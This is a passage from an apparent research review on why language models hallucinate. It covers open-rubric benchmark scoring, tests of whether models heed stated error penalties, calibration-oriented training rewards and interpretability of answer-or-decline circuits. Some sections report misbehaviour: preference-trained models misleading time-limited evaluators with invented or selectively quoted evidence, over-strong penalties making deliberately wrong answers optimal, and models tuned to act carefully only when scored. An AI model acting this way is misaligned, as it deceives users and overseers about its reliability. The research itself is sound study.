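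Kalai and colleagues picked a few benchmarks that were prominent in 2025, so nine out of ten isn't an estimate for benchmarks in general. Abstention also matters more for some of these tests than others. IFEval checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit, and a model has little reason to abstain from that. SWE-bench is a better example of the problem, because a programmer would much rather hear that a model couldn't fix a bug than receive a broken fix, but both outcomes score zero.

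Some tests already count errors separately. SimpleQA records abstentions, and Wei and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible while not attempting those it isn't confident about. The preprint argues that adding more tests like this won't be enough, and compares hallucination with a model's habit of opening replies with "Certainly". One new test can discourage that habit, because dropping the word barely affects scores on other tests. But abstaining lowers a model's score on every test that uses accuracy, so a developer who cares about the overall ranking will lose more on those tests than a single hallucination test can make up for.

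### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing the existing benchmarks. Each question would come with an open rubric stating the penalty for an error and that "I don't know" scores zero. For a 90% threshold, the instructions would tell the model that an error loses 9 points and that it should answer only if it is more than 90% confident. For a threshold of zero, they would tell it to make its best guess.

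Earlier researchers had already penalised errors, but most didn't tell the model the penalty. Without that information, a model can't calculate whether an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth giving. Developers would also disagree about which hidden penalty was fair. The preprint accepts that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm an error does, but says that harm varies too much between uses and users for this to be practical. With an open rubric, the penalty can be somewhat arbitrary or even random, because every model is told it in advance.

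An open rubric also lets testers check for what the preprint calls behavioural calibration, which means that a model answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and otherwise abstains. They can ask the same questions with different penalties and compare the rates of right and wrong answers. The model doesn't need to state a percentage, which can sound absurd in conversation, as in the preprint's example of a model claiming to be "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

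### The four-model experiment

For their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes published with their code, the models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

Kalai and colleagues used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With the open rubric, the prompt included the penalty, so they had to query each model separately for each penalty. With the closed rubric, the model saw only the question, so its answers could not depend on the penalty. They therefore collected those answers once and scored them under each of the four penalties.

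They also tried to reduce hallucination by asking the model each question twice and replacing its answer with "I don't know" if the two answers disagreed. This should work well for facts the model never learned, like the birthday for which a DeepSeek model gave three different dates, but it can't catch an error that the model repeats.

With the closed rubric, the check reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, while its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. These percentages give the following scores per 100 questions:

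| Penalty *L* | One answer | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 61 |
| 1 | 43 | 52 |
| 3 | −13 | 34 |
| 9 | −181 | −20 |

The check withheld 29 answers per 100 questions, of which 19 were wrong and 10 were right. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses *L* points, the check improves the score when 19*L* is greater than 10, which means *L* is more than about half a point. Few people who plan to act on an answer would set the penalty for a false one lower than that. On an accuracy leaderboard, though, the check lowers the score by ten points, because accuracy counts only right answers.

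An open rubric removes this trade-off because the developer no longer has to choose one behaviour for every penalty. When the penalty stated in the instructions is zero, the system can skip the check and give its best guess, which keeps Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at 71%. When the stated penalty is 3, the system can use the check and score 34 instead of −13. With a closed rubric, the system has to treat both cases alike, so reducing errors also lowers accuracy.

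Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 when they saw only the question, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Even with the check, Gemini 3 Pro scored below zero at a penalty of 9, because only 61 of its 70 remaining answers (87%) were right and it needed 90% to break even.

These scores would be much better on ordinary questions, because SimpleQA contains only questions that earlier models had got wrong. A model that answered 95% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly would score 80 at a penalty of 3 and 50 at a penalty of 9. The experiment also covers only short factual questions, where it is easy to tell whether two answers agree. Comparing two biographies or two pieces of software would be harder.

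Large penalties also magnify the effect of faulty questions. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the documentation for an open collection of model tests, says that the original benchmark has noisy and incorrect labels and that a cleaned set of 1,000 questions is available. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of questions were faulty. If the grader marked a perfect model wrong on all of them, the model would score about 97 under accuracy but about 70 at a penalty of 9.

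### Do models respond to stated penalties?

Open rubrics would reward a model for adjusting its caution to the penalty. Other researchers have tested whether current models do this when the prompt specifies the stakes.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several prompts in *I-CALM* on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The main prompt stated that a right answer would score 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), which is higher than 0.4 only when *p* is above 70%. The prompt also asked the model to state its confidence and included five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

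After each abstention, Zong and colleagues made the model give its best guess. This let them see whether it had declined questions it would have got wrong or had just declined more often. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, with scores calculated from the rates they report.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
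| Question only | 45% | 52% | 3% | −6 | −110 |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 23% | 6% | 71% | +16 | +3 |
| I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% | +16 | −24 |

I-CALM cut wrong answers by more than half but also lost about a fifth of the right ones. The model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. The benefit carried over to other models and question sets. In 14 of 15 combinations, the full prompt separated right answers from wrong ones better than simpler versions did.

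Zong and colleagues think the plain "I don't know" instruction makes models abstain too often. This is clearly right for Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, which answered only 0.2% of questions under that instruction. For GPT-5 mini, it depends on the penalty for an error. The two prompts tie at a penalty of 1, and the plain instruction does better at 3.

GPT-5 mini still answered too often under the scoring rule stated in I-CALM's prompt. About 64% of the answers it gave were right, below the 70% needed for answering to score as well as declining. It scored about 34 points per 100 questions, and would have scored 40 by declining every question.

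Extreme payoffs gave the clearest evidence that the model wasn't weighing them. In one comparison, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 without changing the other payoffs. This raised the threshold from 70% to 99.4%, so the model should have declined nearly every question. Its error rate among the questions it answered stayed at about 42%, and their other figures imply that it still answered about 69% of questions.

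Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had much more effect. The share of answers that were false fell to 28.5%, and the same calculation suggests GPT-5 mini answered about 43% of questions. So it did not follow the break-even rule, under which it should have answered none because even a right answer earned only 1 point. Perhaps the large reward worked mainly by indicating that declining was acceptable.

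In *Good Memory Has ECC*, Berman and Deng (2026) found an even weaker response in vision-language models. They showed each model a long sequence of numbers or video frames, then asked whether a short sequence had appeared in it. The model could answer yes, answer no, or abstain. Under one prompt, a right answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 1, for a threshold of 25%. Under the other, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4, for a threshold of 80%.

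About half the correct answers were yes, so a blind guess had roughly a 50% chance of being right. It would earn an average of 1 point per question under the first prompt's payoffs and lose an average of 1.5 under the second's. A model with a poor memory should therefore always answer under the first prompt and usually abstain under the second.

None of the models abstained meaningfully more often when errors were penalized more heavily, and many abstained more under the lenient payoffs. The questions they answered under the lenient payoffs but skipped under the harsh ones were generally ones they had got wrong, so knowing the payoffs slightly improved most models' scores. Many still scored below zero. Recalling random sequences is very different from answering factual questions, but it ensures that a model can't have learned the answers in training.

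In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li similarly describe frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt states a penalty for errors. Given this and the results from PopQA and the memory test, adding a sentence about penalties to a benchmark probably wouldn't reduce errors much at first. But Kalai and colleagues' proposal doesn't depend on an immediate effect. They want open rubrics to show which models respond to the stakes, so that developers have a reason to train models to do so.

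### Objections to changing the scoring

People seldom tell a chatbot how confident it must be before it answers. A developer could also train a model to be careful only when it sees a scoring rule, which would improve its benchmark results without helping ordinary users. The preprint allows for system messages, which suggests that a company building an application could set a confidence threshold in the model's standing instructions. A hospital could require 95% confidence, for example, while a quiz app could require none. This would help when the company knows the stakes, but a general chatbot would still have to infer them from the conversation, and open rubrics don't test that skill.

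There is also some evidence against the preprint's suggestion that one model could be best at every stated threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports that separate models, each trained for a single penalty, currently outperform one model trained to adapt to different penalties. That may only reflect the training method, but developers can't assume that it will be easy to teach a model to adapt.

**People may dislike frequent refusals.** With the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro declined about 30% of SimpleQA questions. A user who got that many refusals might well switch to a chatbot that always answers. About two thirds of the withheld answers were wrong, so the user would often get a false answer instead, and might not find out. This is a serious commercial objection that better scoring can't remove, but it is weaker for everyday questions, where models are right more often and have less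 reason to abstain. The developer can also choose a lower threshold, or show an uncertain answer with a warning.

Some refusals are mistakes. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, told three older OpenAI models to abstain when they lacked evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then also declined one of the ten questions they had enough information to answer. Scoring by penalty discourages this because every needless refusal loses a point the model could have earned.

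**Estimating uncertainty takes extra computation.** Asking every question twice roughly doubles the computation needed. Hintsanen's method generated three answers and then tried a rephrased question. Extra answers also don't always reveal errors. When two supplied sources disagreed, the method let through false answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 70% of the time, because the models consistently based their answers on one source. The test had only ten such questions, so the exact figure means little, but any check that compares repeated answers can miss consistent errors.

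The extra computation needed for a second answer is easier to justify when an error could do serious harm, such as a wrong dose of a drug, and a system could run the check only in those cases. Asking the model to state its confidence in the same response, as I-CALM does, adds very little computation. When Zong and colleagues removed that request in their tests, GPT-5 mini declined far more questions and was worse at choosing which ones to decline, so even an imperfect confidence figure was useful.

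**Right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories.** The preprint acknowledges this by calling its own scheme a "false trichotomy". One wrong date makes a whole biography count as wrong, as in the theory of pretraining. The scheme also has no category for an answer that hedges or leaves out a doubtful detail, and it ignores context that the grader can't see. For instance, a user who asks about phones but means landlines might get an answer that is true only of mobiles. The preprint argues that three categories are still better than two, which is fair for short questions with one answer. For long answers, a grader would need to check the claims separately, and a single penalty for the whole response would tend to push models towards saying as little as possible.

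**Scoring may sustain guessing without causing it.** The theory of pretraining gives reasons to expect false answers before anyone runs a benchmark, so accuracy scoring can't be the original cause. Kalai and colleagues claim that accuracy scoring helps hallucination persist through post-training, because developers lose points when they reduce errors. In the four-model experiment, that loss was ten points for Gemini 3 Pro, but the experiment does not show that any developer gave up a useful technique to avoid it.

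The weak response to stated penalties doesn't settle the matter either. Models might fail to adjust to a penalty because developers selected them for accuracy, because they poorly estimate their chances of being right, or because their training rarely included such instructions. Changing the benchmarks directly addresses only the first of these causes. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what training rewards and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

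## Training experiments: what rewarding correct or pleasing answers does to confidence

Zong and colleagues stated payoffs in the prompt, which doesn't change the model. Other researchers have changed what is rewarded during training, then measured the model's confidence and how often it abstains. Rewarding only correct answers made small open models more overconfident and much less likely to say "I don't know". Rewarding answers that people like has had more mixed effects. A better reward can undo much of the damage, but it helps less on questions unlike those used in training.

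### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence is the GPT-4 result that Kalai and colleagues cited, which comes from two charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI treated the probability that GPT-4 assigned to each multiple-choice option as its confidence. The expected calibration error rose about tenfold, from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training. GPT-4 had not become less knowledgeable, since its average score on multiple-choice exams barely changed, and it had become much better at rejecting popular misconceptions. The charts compare only the start and end of post-training, so we can't tell from them which part worsened calibration.

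Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to questions without listed options. They asked each question 50 times and, like Wei and colleagues, took the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They counted answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as one. In more than 650 tests on mathematics and trivia, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters, but post-trained versions were often overconfident.

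A simple case shows why pretraining and training on a reward affect confidence differently. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to a type of question, and the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. Its pretraining loss is lowest when it gives the first answer with a probability of 60% and the second with a probability of 40%. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward for that mixture is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while the average for always giving the first answer is 0.60. Training on the reward therefore pushes the model towards giving the first answer every time. By Nakkiran and colleagues' measure, it would then be 100% confident but still right only 60% of the time.

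Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed this drift in Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it on competition mathematics, rewarding each correct final answer. On problems from a 2024 contest, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, while its accuracy improved by less. A version of expected calibration error that counts only overconfident answers rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

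### Why a 1-or-0 reward discourages abstention

Such training normally uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and is updated to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. In GRPO, a common version, the weight of each attempt is its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.

Suppose a model attempts a hard problem eight times. It gives five wrong answers, says "I don't know" twice and guesses correctly once. The correct guess scores 1 and the other attempts score 0, so the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each attempt's weight is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +2.65 for the guess and −0.38 for every other attempt. Training therefore makes the guess more likely and discourages each abstention as much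 as each error. If all eight attempts had scored 0, every weight would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement finetuning to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They then tested how often the models declined to answer questions that have no answer, using three sets of questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions in one set before training and 8% afterwards. After training, no model declined more than 16% of any set, and in eight of the twelve tests the rate was 1% or lower.

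In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem said the list starts at 1. This version omits that fact, so more than one answer is possible, but the trained model assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. In three of the four models, this largely fixed the problem with a modest loss of accuracy.

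| Model | Unanswerable problems declined, ordinary training | Declined, with 10% unanswerable | School mathematics accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

The smallest model did not reliably decline to answer unanswerable problems until they made up about 30% of the training set. Accuracy also fell more on some harder tests, by up to ten points on a set of 40 contest problems.

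The models' tendency to decline carried over from mathematical questions to factual ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 9% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, before the training and 99% after it. Shi and colleagues conclude that their models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but their tests can't establish that because they checked for lost accuracy only on mathematical questions. A model that declined every factual question, including easy ones, would have scored 100% on the unanswerable set.

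*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a much wider range of questions, drawn from 20 datasets. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The study compared two models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary assistants they were built on. On questions where the models should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

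Those two reasoning models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1, learned by imitating worked solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a reward. Tülu 3 is a better test because the Allen Institute for AI released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Training on example answers and then on preferences mostly increased abstention, and the final stage, which rewarded correct answers, reduced it. The main exception was questions with missing details, where abstention had already fallen sharply during training on example answers.

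### Penalising misplaced confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried a different reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with every answer. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between *q* and that 1 or 0. The total is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

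If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right, its expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true chance, which earns *p*² on average. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

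This reward teaches a model to give doubtful answers low confidence rather than to abstain. "I don't know" with zero confidence earns 0, and an answer with any chance of being right earns more on average if the stated confidence matches that chance. A company using the model can then withhold answers whose confidence falls below a threshold that suits the task.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Suppose a tester picks a confidence threshold *t* at random, with a probability density of 2(1 − *t*), and sets the penalty for errors to match. A model that answers only when its stated confidence exceeds *t* would earn exactly Damani and colleagues' reward on average, so training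 on that reward is like training for every threshold at once.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

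| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward improved calibration on HotpotQA, because accuracy rose by 23 points, but worsened it on the other datasets. These errors are for confidence that the model states as a number, which explains why even the pretrained model did badly. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA, but on unfamiliar questions, stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

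The better reward mattered more than having the model reason about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

### When the penalty is too strong

A larger Brier penalty can make deliberate failure a model's best strategy, even if the penalty is meant to make the model more honest. If the reward is the Brier penalty alone, a model can get the best possible score, zero, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the reward is correctness minus twice the penalty, a model that tries to answer correctly and states its true chance of being right, *p*, earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average. This is negative when *p* is below one half, so the model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

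Tan and colleagues tested these rewards and several others on three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows their results for Google's Gemma 4 E2B on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 30% | +46 points |
| Correctness only | 40% | +59 points |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 42% | −6 points |
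| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 30% | +9 points |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | +5 points |

Rewarding correctness alone produced answers with an average confidence of 98%, but only 40% of them were right. With the doubled penalty, the models tended to give up on harder questions, with responses such as "Unknown" at zero confidence. This didn't happen in every case, as Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell to almost zero on one mathematics dataset but hardly changed on another.

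The single Brier penalty did much better. Its average error was small, but Gemma was still underconfident by 18 points on easy questions and overconfident by 6 on hard ones. As expected from the formula, the penalty also did little to restore abstention. Gemma declined about 22% of the questions before training, 0.3% after training for correctness and 1.6% after training with the Brier penalty. Some related rewards left the rate between 14% and 21%, so the formula alone doesn't predict how often a trained model will decline.

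Researchers also disagree about whether better calibration reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues' reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point, but Ma and colleagues found a noticeable loss when they used the same reward to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. They attribute the loss to a conflict in overconfident models, where changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. The loss is consistent with Damani and colleagues' proof, which identifies the best possible behaviour but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

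Ma and colleagues' solution is to reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. They also compare the confidence with the model's success rate over several attempts, which is a less noisy target than a single result. On five mathematics tests, the method reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reward training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which training can adjust directly. It reports the best accuracy and calibration of the methods it compares. Both methods were tested on mathematics and programming, so it is not yet known whether the gains would carry over to obscure facts.

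### Rewards for approval

Developers can't grade most advice, explanations or essays automatically, so they use preference training. If the people rating the answers can't easily tell which claims are true, they may reward a confident tone instead.

There is good evidence that human raters favor confident answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023) found that assertive wording made people perceive fewer factual errors. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in the human ratings that developers use for preference training. Reward models, which learn to predict such ratings, have a similar bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) found that they tended to prefer answers with high confidence scores attached to them over answers with low scores, whether or not the answer was good.

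Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effect of preference training from that of other post-training by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The pretrained version and one trained on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third, which had also gone through preference training, was much less well calibrated. GPT-4 supplied the preference ratings, so the result is about training on a model's preferences, not directly on people's.

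Preference training could also make false answers harder to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the original form of preference training. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. Preference training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the passages and 18.3% for the programs. Some answers supported a wrong conclusion with invented or selectively quoted evidence, and some faulty programs passed the evaluators' simple tests.

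Nobody had asked the models to mislead, so the training alone produced the effect. Without the time limit, evaluators would catch more of the errors, but many people spend only a few minutes checking a chatbot's answer, if they check it at all.

Later results count against the broader claim that preference training always makes models hide their uncertainty. In Tülu 3, it mostly increased abstention on unanswerable questions. This may be because raters can easily see that a question about a dog's medicine dose can't be answered without the dog's weight, so a refusal looks sensible, but can't see that a plausible date is wrong. Katherine Tian and colleagues also found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that preference-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. The GPT-4 charts used answer probabilities, so they may overstate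 the harm to a user who asks the model how sure it is.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training often begins with example answers for the model to imitate. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that this can teach the model to hallucinate. If an example gives a fact that the model didn't learn in pretraining, the model may learn to give specific answers even when it has no information. Whoever writes the example can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

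Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They questioned a Google model repeatedly to find out which facts it could already state correctly, then fine-tuned copies of it on short questions and answers. They varied the share of new facts but kept the total number of examples the same.

The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than facts consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, it made more errors on other questions, including ones about facts it had known before. The number of errors rose roughly in line with the number of unfamiliar examples learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had learned few of the unfamiliar facts.

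This is evidence that new facts can do harm, but it doesn't confirm Schulman's explanation. The model might have learned a general habit of inventing answers, or the new facts might have interfered with its memory of old ones. Examples of "I don't know" would address the habit but not the interference. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the effect as a problem that still needs a fix.

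Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of their model on 500 example analyses of uncertainty. Its calibration on other subjects improved, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for a copy trained without this step. They suggest that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

### From small open models to current systems

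Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and trained them briefly on one kind of task. The reward arithmetic applies to models of any size, but the strength of the effect in current chatbots is much less certain, because their developers combine many tasks and rewards and rarely release copies of the model from each stage of training.

Making models larger is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found almost no difference in how well they abstained. But those models are from 2024, and developers have since begun to train for abstention directly.

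OpenAI rewarded GPT-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, a method similar to Shi and colleagues' use of unanswerable problems. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, although both are reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. A large commercial developer can evidently train a reasoning model to abstain often, but OpenAI changed much else between the two models, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the reward.

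## Evidence from inside the models: how a model decides to answer or decline

A model can learn which questions to decline only if its internal activity differs between those it can answer and those it can't. Several teams have found such a difference for unfamiliar names and for many questions that have no answer, although the models often answered anyway. For false claims about well-known subjects, the difference is much weaker and sometimes missing.

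The methods are the same as in the Othello experiment. Probes here use a model's internal activity (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text) to predict, for example, whether an answer will be wrong. Interventions change that activity to test whether it affects the answer.

Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC. This is the chance that the probe scores two questions in the correct order, when one is picked at random from those the model will get right and the other from those it will get wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

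### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the model's internal activity into thousands of "features", many of which respond to one recognisable kind of text. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

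Boosting this feature made the smaller chat model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting a known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. These interventions were strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in larger models.

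The features came from the pretrained model but controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have used a distinction the model had already learned.

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in the company's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The chat format alone activates features that favour declining, so the model declines by default. Features for familiar names or topics suppress that default. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it said it could find no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

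This mechanism can misfire when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, which held back the refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined. But the account is incomplete, because activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

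Unfamiliar names don't always trigger a refusal. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on invented subjects and found that the type of fact requested predicted how often they made up an answer, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. The models made up answers more often when a single simple formula could roughly convert a model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer, and such a formula gives a result even for an invented subject.

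### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer questions that have no available answer. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks:

- KUQ has general questions with no definite answer.
- SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer.
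- MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, and the unanswerable ones lack a document they need.

Just before its first word, a model gives a score to every token it could produce. Nguyen and colleagues identified the tokens that usually open a refusal, such as the start of "Insufficient evidence", and treated all others as opening an answer. They then calculated a margin:

Δ = highest score for an answering token − highest score for a declining token

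A positive margin favours answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The mean AUROC was 0.81, so a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time. Yet the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. The margins of the two groups overlap, so any cut-off would misclassify some questions, and these errors alone don't show that the models failed to use the information they had.

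The team then looked for the components behind the margin. A model's final scores come from adding up the outputs of its attention heads, which move information between words, and its MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. Nguyen and colleagues gave each component a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on) and adjusted the dials in three steps:

1. They set the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
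2. Starting from those settings, they added pressure to turn every dial up. They labelled the components that still stayed off "abstention-promoting".
3. Starting again from the settings in step 1, they added pressure to turn every dial down. They labelled the components that still stayed on "commitment-promoting".

Most components followed the pressure. Those that resisted it, typically about 5% of the total, make up a group named the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

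The components that promote committing to an answer tend to come earlier. On unanswerable questions, the push towards answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, even when the model ended up declining. When it declined, the margin in favour of answering fell sharply only after that point. When it answered anyway, the late correction was too weak to cancel the earlier push.

Amplifying the late components mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The table shows averages across the ten models. The bottom right figure is calculated from the reported accuracy, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

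| | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified margin | 32% | 30% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 21% | 42% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 42% | 20% |
| Small added classifier | 13% | about 25% |

The added classifier is a small network that receives each circuit component's contribution separately, before the model adds them together. Its decisions to answer or decline were correct 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the margin. This is better evidence of unused information than the 27% figure, because the classifier reduced both kinds of error. However, most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals, and the table shows only a modest fall in unsupported answers. On two sets of questions that the classifier had not been trained on, the average gain was 6.9 points.

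A classifier of the same size using random components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin, so the choice of components mattered. But an existing detector using a model's full internal activity reached about 79%, which suggests that much of the same information can be obtained without locating the circuit.

The labels "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" also oversimplify what the components do. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the commitment-promoting components, the models switched from declining to answering far more often than from answering to declining. These components also help separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so removing them makes the models worse at telling the two apart. The account of an early push and a weak late correction describes the overall pattern better than it describes any single component.

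### Hallucination-associated neurons

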